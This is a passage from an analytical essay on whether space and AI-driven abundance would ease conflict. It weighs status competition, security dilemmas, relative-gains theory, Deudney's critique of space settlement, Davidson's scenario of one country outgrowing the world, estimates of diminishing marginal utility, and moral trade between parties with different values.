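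If Wohlforth is right, this is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent war by dividing space equally. An even split is the obvious fair division of resources, but it also leaves the status ranking most open to dispute. A very unequal split would make the ranking clear, but it would give the weaker side other worries, including its safety.

The long peace among major powers since 1991 fits Wohlforth's theory but does not establish it. In the version of his argument in Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (eds., 2012), he acknowledges that most scholars attribute the peace to other causes, such as nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy and the declining benefits of conquest.

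### Adding rank to the two-party example

A small change to the earlier example with Drexler's cases shows what concern for rank does to his argument. The change is purely illustrative and does not come from Drexler, Hirsch or Frank. As before, two parties start with 0.5 each, the total grows to 1,000, and one of them can accept an even split or try to take 90%. A conflict leaves both with their original 0.5. Each party's utility is now the logarithm of its own holdings plus the logarithm of its holdings divided by its rival's:

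U(A) = ln(A) + ln(A/B)

If the two parties have equal holdings, the second term is ln(1), which is zero. If one holds 90% and the other 10%, the term is ln(9), or about 2.20, for the first and about −2.20 for the second.

| Total grows to 1,000 | Own holdings only | Own holdings and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an even split | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Gain from taking 90% | 7.50 | 9.69 |
| Extra gain from grabbing | 0.59 | 2.79 |
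| Change for the party left with 10% | +5.30 | +3.10 |
| Risk of conflict at which grabbing stops paying | 8% | 29% |

The even split is worth the same as before, because neither party moves ahead. Grabbing is worth much more than before, so a party that cares about rank would accept up to a 29% risk of conflict, while one that cares only about its own holdings would accept up to 8%.

No increase in the total removes this extra incentive, because the rank term depends only on the ratio of the parties' shares. A 90% share is nine times a 10% share whether the parties are dividing a field or a galaxy. The two parties' rank terms also always add up to zero, so no division of the resources can raise both.

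Abundance still deters grabbing, since a larger total gives the grabber more to lose, but the deterrent grows slowly. To bring the threshold back down to 8%, the total would have to grow by a factor of about 160 trillion, a bigger increase than going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output.

The result is worse for Drexler if material wants can be satisfied. Suppose each party has all it wants for itself once it owns 500, so anything more adds only rank. Grabbing is then worthwhile until the risk of conflict reaches 24%, and that threshold stays the same even if the total grows without limit. If nobody cared about rank, satiation would help Drexler's case by removing the reason to grab.

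Concern for rank also affects whether the victim resists. In the table, the party left with 10% is still better off than it was at the start, so it would accept this rather than fight. If both parties gave rank two and a half times as much weight, the victim would prefer a conflict that left both equal and poor. The grabber would then tolerate a 47% risk of conflict, but a victim certain to resist would make that risk 100%. Strong concern for rank might therefore keep the peace if each side understood how much the other cared, but it would lead to war if the grabber underestimated the victim's concern.

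This formula gives a small lead very little value, but a small lead matters a lot to the yacht owners. If all that matters is being first, 51% is as good as 90%, and the loser could keep almost half of everything, though the two sides would still have to settle who gets the 51%.

### More than one ladder

One reply is that people can rank themselves on many different scales. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can make 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours make only one. He thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a star professional, arrives. Nozick thought people base their self-esteem on how they differ from others, so if a society equalised incomes, they would compare themselves by something else. He thought it would help more if people had different views of what matters, because each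 person would then have a better chance of finding something that they do fairly well and that some others value.

Keynes expected such a change once accumulating wealth was no longer socially important. He thought people would then see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some would still chase wealth blindly, but the rest would no longer have to applaud them. Since status depends partly on what other people admire, this could make a large fortune much less worth fighting for.

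Distance might also ease competition for status a little. Frank argues that people mostly compare themselves with local rivals and that comparisons with people far away typically don't matter. Settlements light-years apart would each have their own best singer and richest resident, like Nozick's village before the visitor came.

This reply works well for personal rank, but less well for great powers if their leaders all judge each other by the same measures of strength. It helps with unique places only when tastes differ, and it helps very little with authority. A man proud of his chess may not mind that someone else is richer, but he will probably mind being ruled by that person, and the ruler has power over him whether or not he admires it.

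### Unequal but comfortable

Drexler argues in AI Prospects that with great wealth, everyone could live well even if shares stayed very unequal, and he thinks this would ease concern about status. Someone who wants to be nine times as rich as the neighbours would no longer have to keep them poor. People who lose the bidding for the best beach could also live very well somewhere else.

This makes coming second less bad, but still only one side can come first, so it helps mainly when one side is willing to be second. It also doesn't make authority harmless. A government can imprison even a very rich person, and wealth is little consolation for having no say in the laws.

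### Contests with rules

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* imagines a "plastic" world where technology can instantly produce virtually anything people want. Even there, Bostrom makes an exception for positional goods, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). Technology cannot make everyone who wants to win a contest the winner.

Bostrom does not think this is always bad. According to The Economist's review, he regards some competition as a failure of coordination, because everyone would have more time for better things if they all agreed to stop, but he sees other competition, such as sport, as valuable in itself. The review notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom suggests that games could give people something to strive for when machines can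 do all the useful work. Golfers, for example, want to get the ball into the hole with a golf club, so having a machine put it there would not give them what they want.

Sport is zero-sum but usually peaceful, so a desire for rank need not lead to violence. Sport is peaceful in large part because champions have to win under the rules. An army could seize the Olympic stadium and take all the medals, but that would not make its soldiers Olympic champions. A rank that can't be taken by force is fairly safe to compete for, however badly people want it. Military prestige is more dangerous to compete for, because a country can gain it by winning a war.

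Unique places carry a greater risk of conflict, because an army can gain the best valley on Mars by seizing it. The parties could agree to an auction or a lottery, but the agreement would hold only if the loser preferred accepting the result to fighting for the place.

Authority is the hardest case because people can take it by force. In many countries, the losers of an election accept the result and try again, but a general who seizes the presidency controls the police and the treasury much as an elected president does, even if nobody thinks the general won fairly. Abundance could help by letting people leave. If anyone could afford to settle elsewhere, rulers would have to treat their subjects well enough to keep them, and people who like giving orders might have to make do with volunteers. But a ruler who was not content with volunteers would try to stop the others from leaving, and if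 the ruler succeeded, no amount of empty space elsewhere would help them.

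## The view that security and power stay scarce

Two countries that don't care about rank and already have all the wealth they want can still end up in an arms race if each fears the other. Hobbes called this cause of quarrel diffidence. A country's safety depends on its strength relative to potential attackers, so making everyone a thousand times stronger doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. But unlike first place, safety is something two rivals can both have, and much of this debate is about what would make both safe.

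### The security dilemma

Suppose a country buys missiles because it is nervous about its neighbour. The neighbour sees the missiles but can't tell why they were bought, so it buys some too, which the first country takes as proof that it was right to be nervous. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when steps that make one actor safer make others less safe. In *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, Taliaferro describes how two states that each want only security can fall into a spiral of hostility this way. He adds that leaders often choose expansion because they mistakenly believe that only aggression can make their states secure. Greater wealth does not stop the spiral, and it pays for more missiles.

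Jervis (1978) identified two conditions that ease the dilemma. It helps if defending is easier than attacking, and it helps if defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, so that a country can protect itself without alarming anyone. Together these give four possible worlds:

| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive preparations look different | Safest: countries can protect themselves without causing alarm | Aggression may pay, but preparations for it give a warning |
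| They look the same | Arming causes alarm, but both sides can still be secure | Most dangerous: each side has reason to strike first |

Geography and technology determine which of these worlds countries live in, so wealth matters only indirectly. Jervis also used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. He concluded that cooperation is more likely when the players have a lot to gain from it and a lot to lose if it fails, and when a player who cheats gains little and the victim loses little. Abundance helps with the first two conditions, which Drexler emphasises, but it could make the last two harder to meet, because a successful cheat might take a solar system instead of a province.

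Weapons in space often look threatening whatever their purpose. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that militaries use satellites to detect missile launches and nuclear explosions. A country that suddenly lost its satellites would be much less sure whether it was under attack, and might respond as if it were. Defensive weapons can also cause alarm. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile-defence programme, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. A country that could shoot down every missile fired at it could also attack without fearing retaliation. Parrack expects the United States to build such a capability and hold back from using it, but its rivals can hardly rely on that.

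### When a rival's gain becomes a threat

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that fear also makes states turn down profitable deals. A partner that gains more from a deal could later use the difference to threaten them, so states try to stop others from getting ahead even at some cost to themselves. Grieco's states want to keep their position because they want to be safe, whereas Wohlforth's want status for its own sake. Grieco expressed the idea as a formula:

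U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state worries about the gap. If a deal gives the state 1 and its partner 3, it is worth 1 − 2k to the state, which refuses whenever k is more than a half. If both gains are a thousand times larger and k stays the same, the deal is worth a thousand times (1 − 2k), and the state still refuses. Making a lopsided deal larger in this way does not make it acceptable.

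Powell (1991), *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, helps to answer whether k would stay the same. The scholars Grieco was criticising assumed that states care mainly about their own gains, while Grieco's side assumed that they care about the gap between their gains and their rivals'. Powell showed that states that want the same things could behave in either way. In his model, states care only about their own wealth, but they worry about a rival's gains when the rival could profitably use them in a war.

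This invented example is simpler than Powell's model but has the same logic. Countries A and B each have 100 units of wealth. A deal would raise A to 120 and B to 160. A country a third richer than its rival is sure to win a war, and the winner takes whatever the war does not destroy.

| | War destroys 20% of all wealth | War destroys 50% of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses the deal | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |
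| A accepts, B keeps the peace | A 120, B 160 | A 120, B 160 |
| A accepts, B attacks | A 0, B 224 | A 0, B 140 |
| What B would do after the deal | Attack | Keep the peace |
| What A does | Refuses | Accepts |

A wants the same thing in both columns and refuses the deal only where B's lead would make conquest profitable. In the less destructive war, B would promise not to attack, since 160 is better than 100, but A could not hold B to the promise later (a commitment problem). The deal becomes safe once war destroys more than 43% of all wealth. Multiplying every figure by a thousand leaves that threshold unchanged, so abundance helps only if it also makes war destroy a larger share of the wealth or makes victory less certain.

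Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are more. Suppose ten countries have 100 units each, and A and B make a deal that gives A 20 more units and B 60 more. A falls 40 behind B but moves 20 ahead of each of the other eight. If A is equally wary of all nine, its relative position has improved on average. Refusing might not help A much, because B could make the deal with another country and leave A behind them both.

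This is encouraging for a future with many space powers, but there may be very few. The Forethought episode discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. Territory is also harder to share than the gains from trade. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which recommends Powell's account, uses the example of India accepting the status quo with China. China keeps what it has, India gets less than it wants, and any goodwill that follows doesn't change that division. The same would be true of an agreement over the Moon or the asteroids, even if both sides were glad to have it.

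### Deudney's case against expansion

In *Dark skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that these dangers are serious enough that humanity should not settle space for at least the next few centuries. He considers settlement a severe threat, whereas space advocates usually describe it as insurance against disasters on Earth. He also thinks the military use of space has already made catastrophic nuclear war more likely, because long-range missiles pass through space on the way to their targets.

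One of his concerns is the space immediately around Earth. Roy (2020), in *Dark Skies*, explains the argument that anyone who can put large solar power stations in orbit can also put large weapons there, which could strike anywhere on Earth within minutes. A country with unchallenged military control of orbit could dictate to all the others, and would in effect be a world government. Roy objects that nuclear weapons don't need to travel through space, since aircraft and cruise missiles can also carry them. This is a fair reply to the claim that space created the nuclear danger, but a weaker one to the worry about domination, because a country can own cruise missiles without being able to stop others from owning them.

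Settlements further out bring other dangers. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) reports that Deudney expects distance to make a common government impossible and settlers to grow apart in values and eventually in their bodies. He notes that European colonisers fought each other for access to the frontier, a lesson that applies even where there are no natives to conquer. Earth would be especially exposed because its strong gravity makes it easy to attack and hard to defend, and technology for deflecting asteroids could also direct them towards it. The fear of attack could push a world government on Earth towards totalitarianism.

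Al Globus, a space settlement advocate, replied in *Not so dark skies*, published in The Space Review. Like Tumlinson, he expects abundant resources and fragile habitats to discourage war. He considers asteroids poor weapons because nuclear weapons are smaller and easier to hide, while moving a large asteroid can take years or decades and a tracking system would probably detect the change in time for others to respond. He also doubts that outside threats produce totalitarianism. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, he argues, faced no greater threats than some countries that stayed free, and North and South Korea had very different governments despite similar circumstances.

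The points about asteroids are strong. The point about resources repeats the argument from abundance, which does not address fear. Fragility may make conflict more likely. If one hit can destroy a habitat, its inhabitants have good reason to behave politely, but in a crisis they also have good reason to strike first. Globus concludes that it is impossible to say whether settlement would make war more or less likely. His main argument is that humanity would be more likely to survive a war if some people lived elsewhere, which could be true even if settlement caused more wars.

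Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, is closer to Deudney. He agrees that an anarchic expansion into space would be dangerous, and thinks the remedy is a stronger United Nations, a world space agency and eventually a federal government for Earth and the settlements. Deudney wrote that humanity is "stuck in an inherited, fragmented, stratified, and violence-prone international system", and that if it can't establish restraints on Earth, it is even less likely to do so in space. Crawford argues that people will have to solve this problem on Earth anyway to survive, and could then extend the solution to space. That seems right, but the case for settlement then depends on a political achievement that nobody is close to.

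Deudney's alternative has a similar weakness. Fenwick notes that Deudney says little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth, and Bayesian Investor complains in *Dark Skies* (2023) that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that his policies would turn out better. If some countries held back and one did not, that country could gain the sort of control over the others that Deudney fears.

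### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's tentative 2025 analysis for Forethought considers whether a country could dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Under ordinary exponential growth, economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do mental and physical work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

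In his simplest version, each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. If it starts with output Y₀, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the speed. The larger economy therefore grows faster, which makes it larger still. For illustration, suppose that country A starts with 60% of world output and B with 40%, that they do not trade or copy each other, and that A initially grows at 6% a year and B at 4%.

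| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The formula sends A's output to infinity shortly after this, so physical limits would have to intervene at some point. By this point, B is three times as rich as it was at the start and is growing faster than ever, yet it has less than 1% of the total. B has done well by the standards of the argument from abundance, but terribly from the point of view of anyone responsible for its defence.

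Trade changes who can outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc and the outcome depends on the bloc's size. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it grew alone, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70% of world output if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

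Davidson does not think dependence on trade would stop a determined leading country from seeking dominance, even though no country makes everything it needs and cutting off trade would be expensive. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised firms in many countries. But if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get trade terms that preserved its lead. When its economy doubles every year or faster, it may be willing to accept a few weeks of slower growth to become dominant.

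Davidson takes the copying of technology more seriously. A leader has to develop new technology, while the countries behind it can buy, imitate or steal it, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. AI may spread in the same way. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would make large profits by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany. Those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made both countries richer. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips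 in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Fear of setting a precedent might also keep a bloc from breaking away from the rest of the world. If 51 of 100 equal owners shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later shut out the remaining 25, and so on. Owners who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure a bloc's members that they would not be next, and a single country has a government to stop half of its economy from breaking away. He thinks it is less likely, but still plausible, that one company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then enough physical capital to overtake everyone else before rivals caught up or a government stepped in.

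Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, which is a large omission when the question is cooperation. In the table, B still has almost a third of world output in year 10, but it can see that its share is falling. If it is ever going to threaten or attack A, it should do so soon. A has reason to expect this and to arm itself. This conflict could arise even if neither country wanted anything the other owned, and even though both would be far richer if they left each other alone.

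### Head starts in space

Copying technology may do less to help countries catch up in space. Davidson gives the example of a country that produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually there is little left to discover, the others catch up, and the lead disappears. But if the country has meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others can copy all its machines and still have only a tenth of the resources to use them on. The country would stay permanently richer because of a temporary lead in technology, even though it claimed no more of space than its share of the world economy.

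The first to expand might also take more than its share, because industry that builds more of itself rewards an early start. Suppose two rivals each double their holdings every year and one starts four years before the other. The early one then always holds 16 times as much, so it has 94% of everything when nothing is left to claim. The split is the same whether they are dividing an asteroid belt or a galaxy. A larger total would raise the latecomer's share only if growth slowed before the resources ran out. The Forethought episode also lists more ordinary advantages of going first, such as taking scarce orbital positions, having more chances to learn from mistakes, and using material already in space instead of launching it from Earth.

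Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, an actor could gain control of Earth, probably through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, to the rest of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of how the long-term future goes, the second about 30%, and the third almost none of it. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the solar system, and if several powers got out, the galaxy would probably be too large for any of them to dominate. Stone thinks the second stage is dangerous because most of the growth comes near the end, so a small head start could become an overwhelming lead. Stone estimates that a rival starting four years late might need to invest about 80 times as much as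 the leader did at the start.

Davidson, commenting on this argument, doubted that the second stage adds much. He suggested that Earth has so much room for growth that faster-than-exponential growth could produce a dominant power before anyone went to space. Another commenter argued that anyone able to build self-expanding industry in space could also build it on Earth, so every capable power would already be racing and none would let another start a year ahead. Stone replied that a country trailing on Earth could devote all its resources to space and overtake the leader there, and that the leader in space might be able to shut others out. A more sceptical commenter thought the technology was much too far off for anyone to develop it discreetly, and doubted that one actor could dominate permanently, given radiation and the difficulty of sending power across the solar system.

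The figures partly support Davidson. In the table above, A passes 99% after growing 250-fold. On Ord's numbers, humanity could increase its energy use about 17,000-fold before it used all the sunlight that falls on Earth, so A could easily grow that much within Earth's limits. But the table assumes that B can't copy A, which Davidson thinks is unlikely by default. If technology spreads and the leading powers are roughly level when they reach Earth's limits, the contest for the Sun will still be open. If one of them is ahead at that point, his argument about unclaimed resources explains why it would hurry into space, and why the others would want to stop it.

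### Safety with a smaller share

New resources can therefore make everyone richer and still start a race, because what each side can force the other to do depends on their shares. Drexler replies that stable and clearly defensive systems could protect even a much poorer party. His reply relies on Jervis's two conditions. If technology met both, a country could accept a small share of an enormous total and be safe as well as rich, and Grieco's k would fall towards zero.

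How small a share would be safe depends on how large the advantage of defence is. If seizing territory costs five times as much as holding it, a country can hold out against a rival up to five times richer that spends the same proportion of its wealth on the military. That would not protect the party left with 10% in Drexler's example, whose rival is nine times richer, but a ratio of ten to one would. Defence is much harder in Davidson's scenario, where A is 6 times richer than B in year 15, more than 13 times richer in year 16, and 126 times richer about seven months later. No fixed advantage for defence protects B for long while A's lead keeps growing like this, so B would have to secure an agreement, or a large enough share of space, before the lead became too large.

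## Whether people's wants level off as they grow richer

A country that feels safe with a small share of space may still want a larger one. How much it would risk for a larger share depends on how much it values the extra resources. The examples so far have mostly used logarithmic utility, where every doubling of resources is worth the same. This is the borderline between two very different cases.

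### The general formula

Economists often write the utility of owning an amount c as

u(c) = c^(1−g) / (1−g)

where g measures how quickly additional resources lose their value. When g is 0, utility is linear, and a rich person values another dollar as much as a poor person does. When g is 1, someone ten times as rich values it a tenth as much, and when g is 2, a hundredth as much. At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, so the logarithm takes its place.

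The table below applies the formula to the earlier two-party example. One party can accept an even split or try to take 90%, and a conflict leaves both with their original 0.5. The calculation is illustrative and is not Drexler's.

| g | Extra gain from grabbing, total of 1.5 | Extra gain from grabbing, total of 1,000 | Risk of conflict at which grabbing stops paying, total of 1.5 | The same risk, total of 1,000 |
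|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.60 | 400 | 71% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 15 | 65% | 26% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 59% | 8% |
| 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 56% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.0009 | 47% | 0.04% |

With a total of 1.5, taking 90% instead of half is worth about 0.6 in every row. As the total T grows, this extra gain changes in proportion to T^(1−g), so it grows for parties with g below 1, stays the same for logarithmic ones, and keeps shrinking for those with g above 1. The risk of a fight that parties would accept for this gain falls in every row, because they would lose the whole expansion in a fight. But for linear parties it never falls below 44%.

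When g is above 1, utility also has a ceiling, so values like these are satiable. If g is 2, someone who goes from 0.5 to 1 gets half the benefit that any increase from 0.5 could bring. If g is 1.26, it takes a thousandfold increase to get about five-sixths of the possible benefit.

However, a higher g makes people more cautious to the same degree whether they are rich or poor. In the earlier case of a war that destroys half of two equal fortunes, grabbing stopped being worthwhile at a risk of 46% with logarithmic utility. That threshold is 62% if g is 0 and 31% if g is 2, for millionaires and owners of galaxies alike.

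### What surveys and choices suggest

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated g from six large surveys that asked people in more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 about their household income and how happy or satisfied they were. For each survey, they found the value of g between 0 and 3 that best fitted the answers, after allowing for factors such as age, education, marriage and work. The six estimates fell between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26, and were similar for men and women and for people with different levels of education.

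This method assumes that each step on a happiness scale represents the same amount of happiness. If happy people squeeze their answers together near the top, wants will seem to level off faster than they really do. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this, but correcting for it only reduced the estimate to 1.24.

Other economists infer g from how people handle risk, since someone whose wants level off quickly should dislike gambling with their wealth. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people's spending over time relates to investment returns. After correcting for unpublished results, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Estimates from individual studies of risky choices vary even more. Layard and colleagues cite one study that found game show contestants nearly indifferent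 to risk, and another of insurance buyers that put the figure above 10.

Layard and colleagues distrust estimates from people's choices, partly because people often misjudge what will make them happy. That is a good reason to prefer happiness surveys when designing taxes. But rulers deciding whether to start a war act on what they expect to enjoy, so estimates from choices may be the better evidence here, although they are much less consistent than estimates from surveys.

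A psychology study, Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), points to a value closer to 1. It used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who recorded how they felt during the day. Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low ones. It kept rising past $75,000 a year, the point where some influential earlier research had suggested it levels off.

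The difference between a g of 1 and a g of 1.26 is modest over the range of incomes people have today but enormous over the range considered here. If g is 1, every doubling is worth the same, but if g is 1.26, each is worth about 16% less than the one before. The fifth doubling is then worth about half as much as the first, and the forty-fifth, which would take humanity roughly to the Sun's full output, is worth less than a two-thousandth as much.

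There is little evidence about very large fortunes. Layard and colleagues left out the top and bottom 5% of incomes because they suspected many of those figures were wrong or temporary, and their graphs show no clear pattern there. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* notes that most research has not looked at people with high incomes. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared a large American sample with two groups of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, and found that happiness kept rising. In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires and found that the richer ones were modestly happier, but only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other. Neither study found a fortune beyond which happiness no longer rises, but $10 million is tiny compared with the resources of a star.

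Happiness may also be the wrong thing to measure. Someone may want a religion to survive for a million years without expecting to feel any happier, and a government has no feelings to report. Surveys that compare people within a country can't easily separate the pleasure of having more from the pleasure of having more than others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a related point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A friend who seems to have no ambitions beyond a comfortable life has never had the chance to rule the universe, so the friend's behaviour is little evidence of what they would do with that chance. This seems right, and it applies to every estimate of g, because those estimates describe what people want from the amounts they can currently get.

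### What people want once they have enough

People can have all the food they want and still want more of other things. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), expect the people who make decisions in a highly automated economy to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. They argue that these decision-makers, as they get richer, will put additional resources into whichever want levels off most slowly, until nearly all their resources go to it.

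Suppose someone values personal spending logarithmically and also has a weak desire to own as many galaxies as possible. The second desire never levels off, but it is so weak that they spend nothing on it until they have a million units of wealth. They would look logarithmic in any survey. If both parties in the earlier example are like this, the risk at which grabbing stops being worthwhile falls from 8% when the total is 1,000 to 4% when it is a million, then rises to 44% when it is a billion. Abundance makes these parties more peaceful until it has satisfied their ordinary wants, and then they start to behave like parties with linear values.

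Some people hope that altruistic wants will level off most slowly, since there is always someone else to help. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but point out that selfish wants can be linear too. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about people a billion times richer, but it suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people philanthropists.

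Linear values could also become more common, or more powerful, than they are today. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who think through their values with the help of very capable AI may be more likely to adopt them. People who care about the distant future as much as the present may also save more, and so end up with more of the world's wealth. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a 2026 note from Forethought, adds that people whose wants level off dislike risk, so they may trade a claim on distant galaxies, which aliens might already occupy, for something safe near Earth. If so, owners with linear values would gradually acquire most of the universe through trades that both sides wanted.

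Nobody can test these predictions yet, and the one about reflection seems especially uncertain, because people could just as well conclude that a billion galaxies are not much better than one. But it might take only a few owners who value resources linearly to cause trouble. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about ambition generally when he says that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going.

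### Trading with people who want different things

Someone who values every additional galaxy equally would have to give up very little to satisfy neighbours whose wants level off. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar future, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible to exist. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. If, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, 4.1 billion galaxies are reachable, the second group would give up less than a billionth of the total.

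This is an example of moral trade, in which parties with different values each get more of what they think good. On a small scale, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. The galactic trade works because the first group is satiable and the second barely cares about location, but it also requires the first group not to mind what happens in the other galaxies.

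In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) gives a simple model of why parties with conflicting values should bargain rather than fight. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most of the wilderness. If they fight, each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control. Each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so each can expect 50 from a fight. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species. The welfarists could then remove most of the suffering insects and leave the animals the ecologists care about, and each side might get a guaranteed 60.

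The compromise beats fighting because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first. When one side is stronger, the terms shift in its favour, but the weaker side still gains. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight and the welfarists 20%. He uses a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with the 80 and 20 they could expect from fighting.

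If both sides have linear values and nothing in common, these gains disappear. Tomasik gives the example of a contest between one party that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, it is indifferent between fighting and a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources. This assumes that fighting destroys nothing, and even slight damage would make both prefer the deal. Some parties would still prefer to fight, such as one that thinks a mind twice as large is four times as valuable (a g of −1). It would rather have an even chance of everything than a guaranteed half, though Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

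Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that linear parties have little to trade, and note that similar values can make this worse. Two people who both care about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. But linear parties can still gain if they need different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side needs planets for their metal and the other needs stars for their energy. If each starts with half of both, they can swap so that each gets twice as much of what it can use.

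They can also look for a hybrid good, something they both value highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Such a good would reduce the temptation to grab resources. If using all the resources for a hybrid good gives each linear party 60% of what it would get by owning everything, then in the two-party example with a total of 1,000, grabbing 90% is worthwhile only if the risk of conflict is below 33%, instead of 44%. If the hybrid good gives each of them 90%, grabbing isn't worth any risk.

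It is hard to say how often such hybrid goods would exist. On one view, the best possible use of a star may be a very particular arrangement of matter, and it would be a coincidence if the same arrangement were almost as good on another view. The 2026 Forethought note points out that even a perfect hybrid good only doubles what two equal parties get. A hundredfold gain would require one good that suited a hundred different sets of values.

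Offering resources can also backfire. Tomasik cites research on sacred values, such as claims to holy land, which found that offers of money make people less willing to compromise. People are more willing to give up something sacred in return for something else sacred, so a deal may still be possible, but offering them extra galaxies might only insult them.

### Goods that everyone values a little

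Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how linear parties could gain much more than a doubling. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it to run simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or to create flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

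If people act separately, each fills their own galaxy with simulations and gets one unit of value. But if they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a thousandth of a unit from each of the million galaxies, for a total of 1,000 units. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Reducing poverty in distant countries is a present-day example.

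A second example in the note shows how this would affect spending. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Their desire for basic goods levels off quickly, and they value a dollar of private luxuries five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private luxuries | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
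| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who agree to contribute | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

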